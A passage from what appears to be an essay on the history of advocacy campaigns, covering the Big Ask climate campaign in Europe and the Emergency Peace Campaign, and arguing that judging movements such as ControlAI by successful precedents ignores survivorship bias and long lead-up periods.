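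The group then helped its sister organisations run the Big Ask elsewhere in Europe, starting in seven countries in February 2008. The results were much weaker at first. The financial crisis had begun, the other groups were smaller, and individual legislators were hard to pressure in countries where people vote for party lists. In Hungary, more than 400 civil society groups supported a draft climate law, but the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden did pass climate laws between 2011 and 2017, but Carter and Childs leave open whether the campaigns contributed.

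The peace movement also has campaigns that few people now cite as models. The Emergency Peace Campaign, one of the three that Kleidman compared, tried to keep the United States neutral as the Second World War approached. It had paid staff, volunteers and the backing of established peace groups, and it lasted from 1936 to 1937.

Successful movements look easier in retrospect than they were. Meyer complains that popular accounts reduce long campaigns to their dramatic final stage. People remember that the Voting Rights Act followed the Selma marches of 1965, but the marches built on the Montgomery bus boycott a decade earlier, which itself built on nearly twenty years of court cases. Similarly, a campaigner who compares ControlAI's first two years with the Big Ask's 18 months should also count the decade or so that Friends of the Earth had already spent learning how to lobby MPs.

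Researchers could get a fairer answer by starting with a list of all campaigns, not just the successful ones. They could take every early day motion from one Parliament that was backed by an organised campaign, then count how many constituents wrote, how many local groups took part, and how many of the motions became law. Most of these campaigns have probably been forgotten, and some might have had volunteers as committed as those who collected postcards for the Big Ask.
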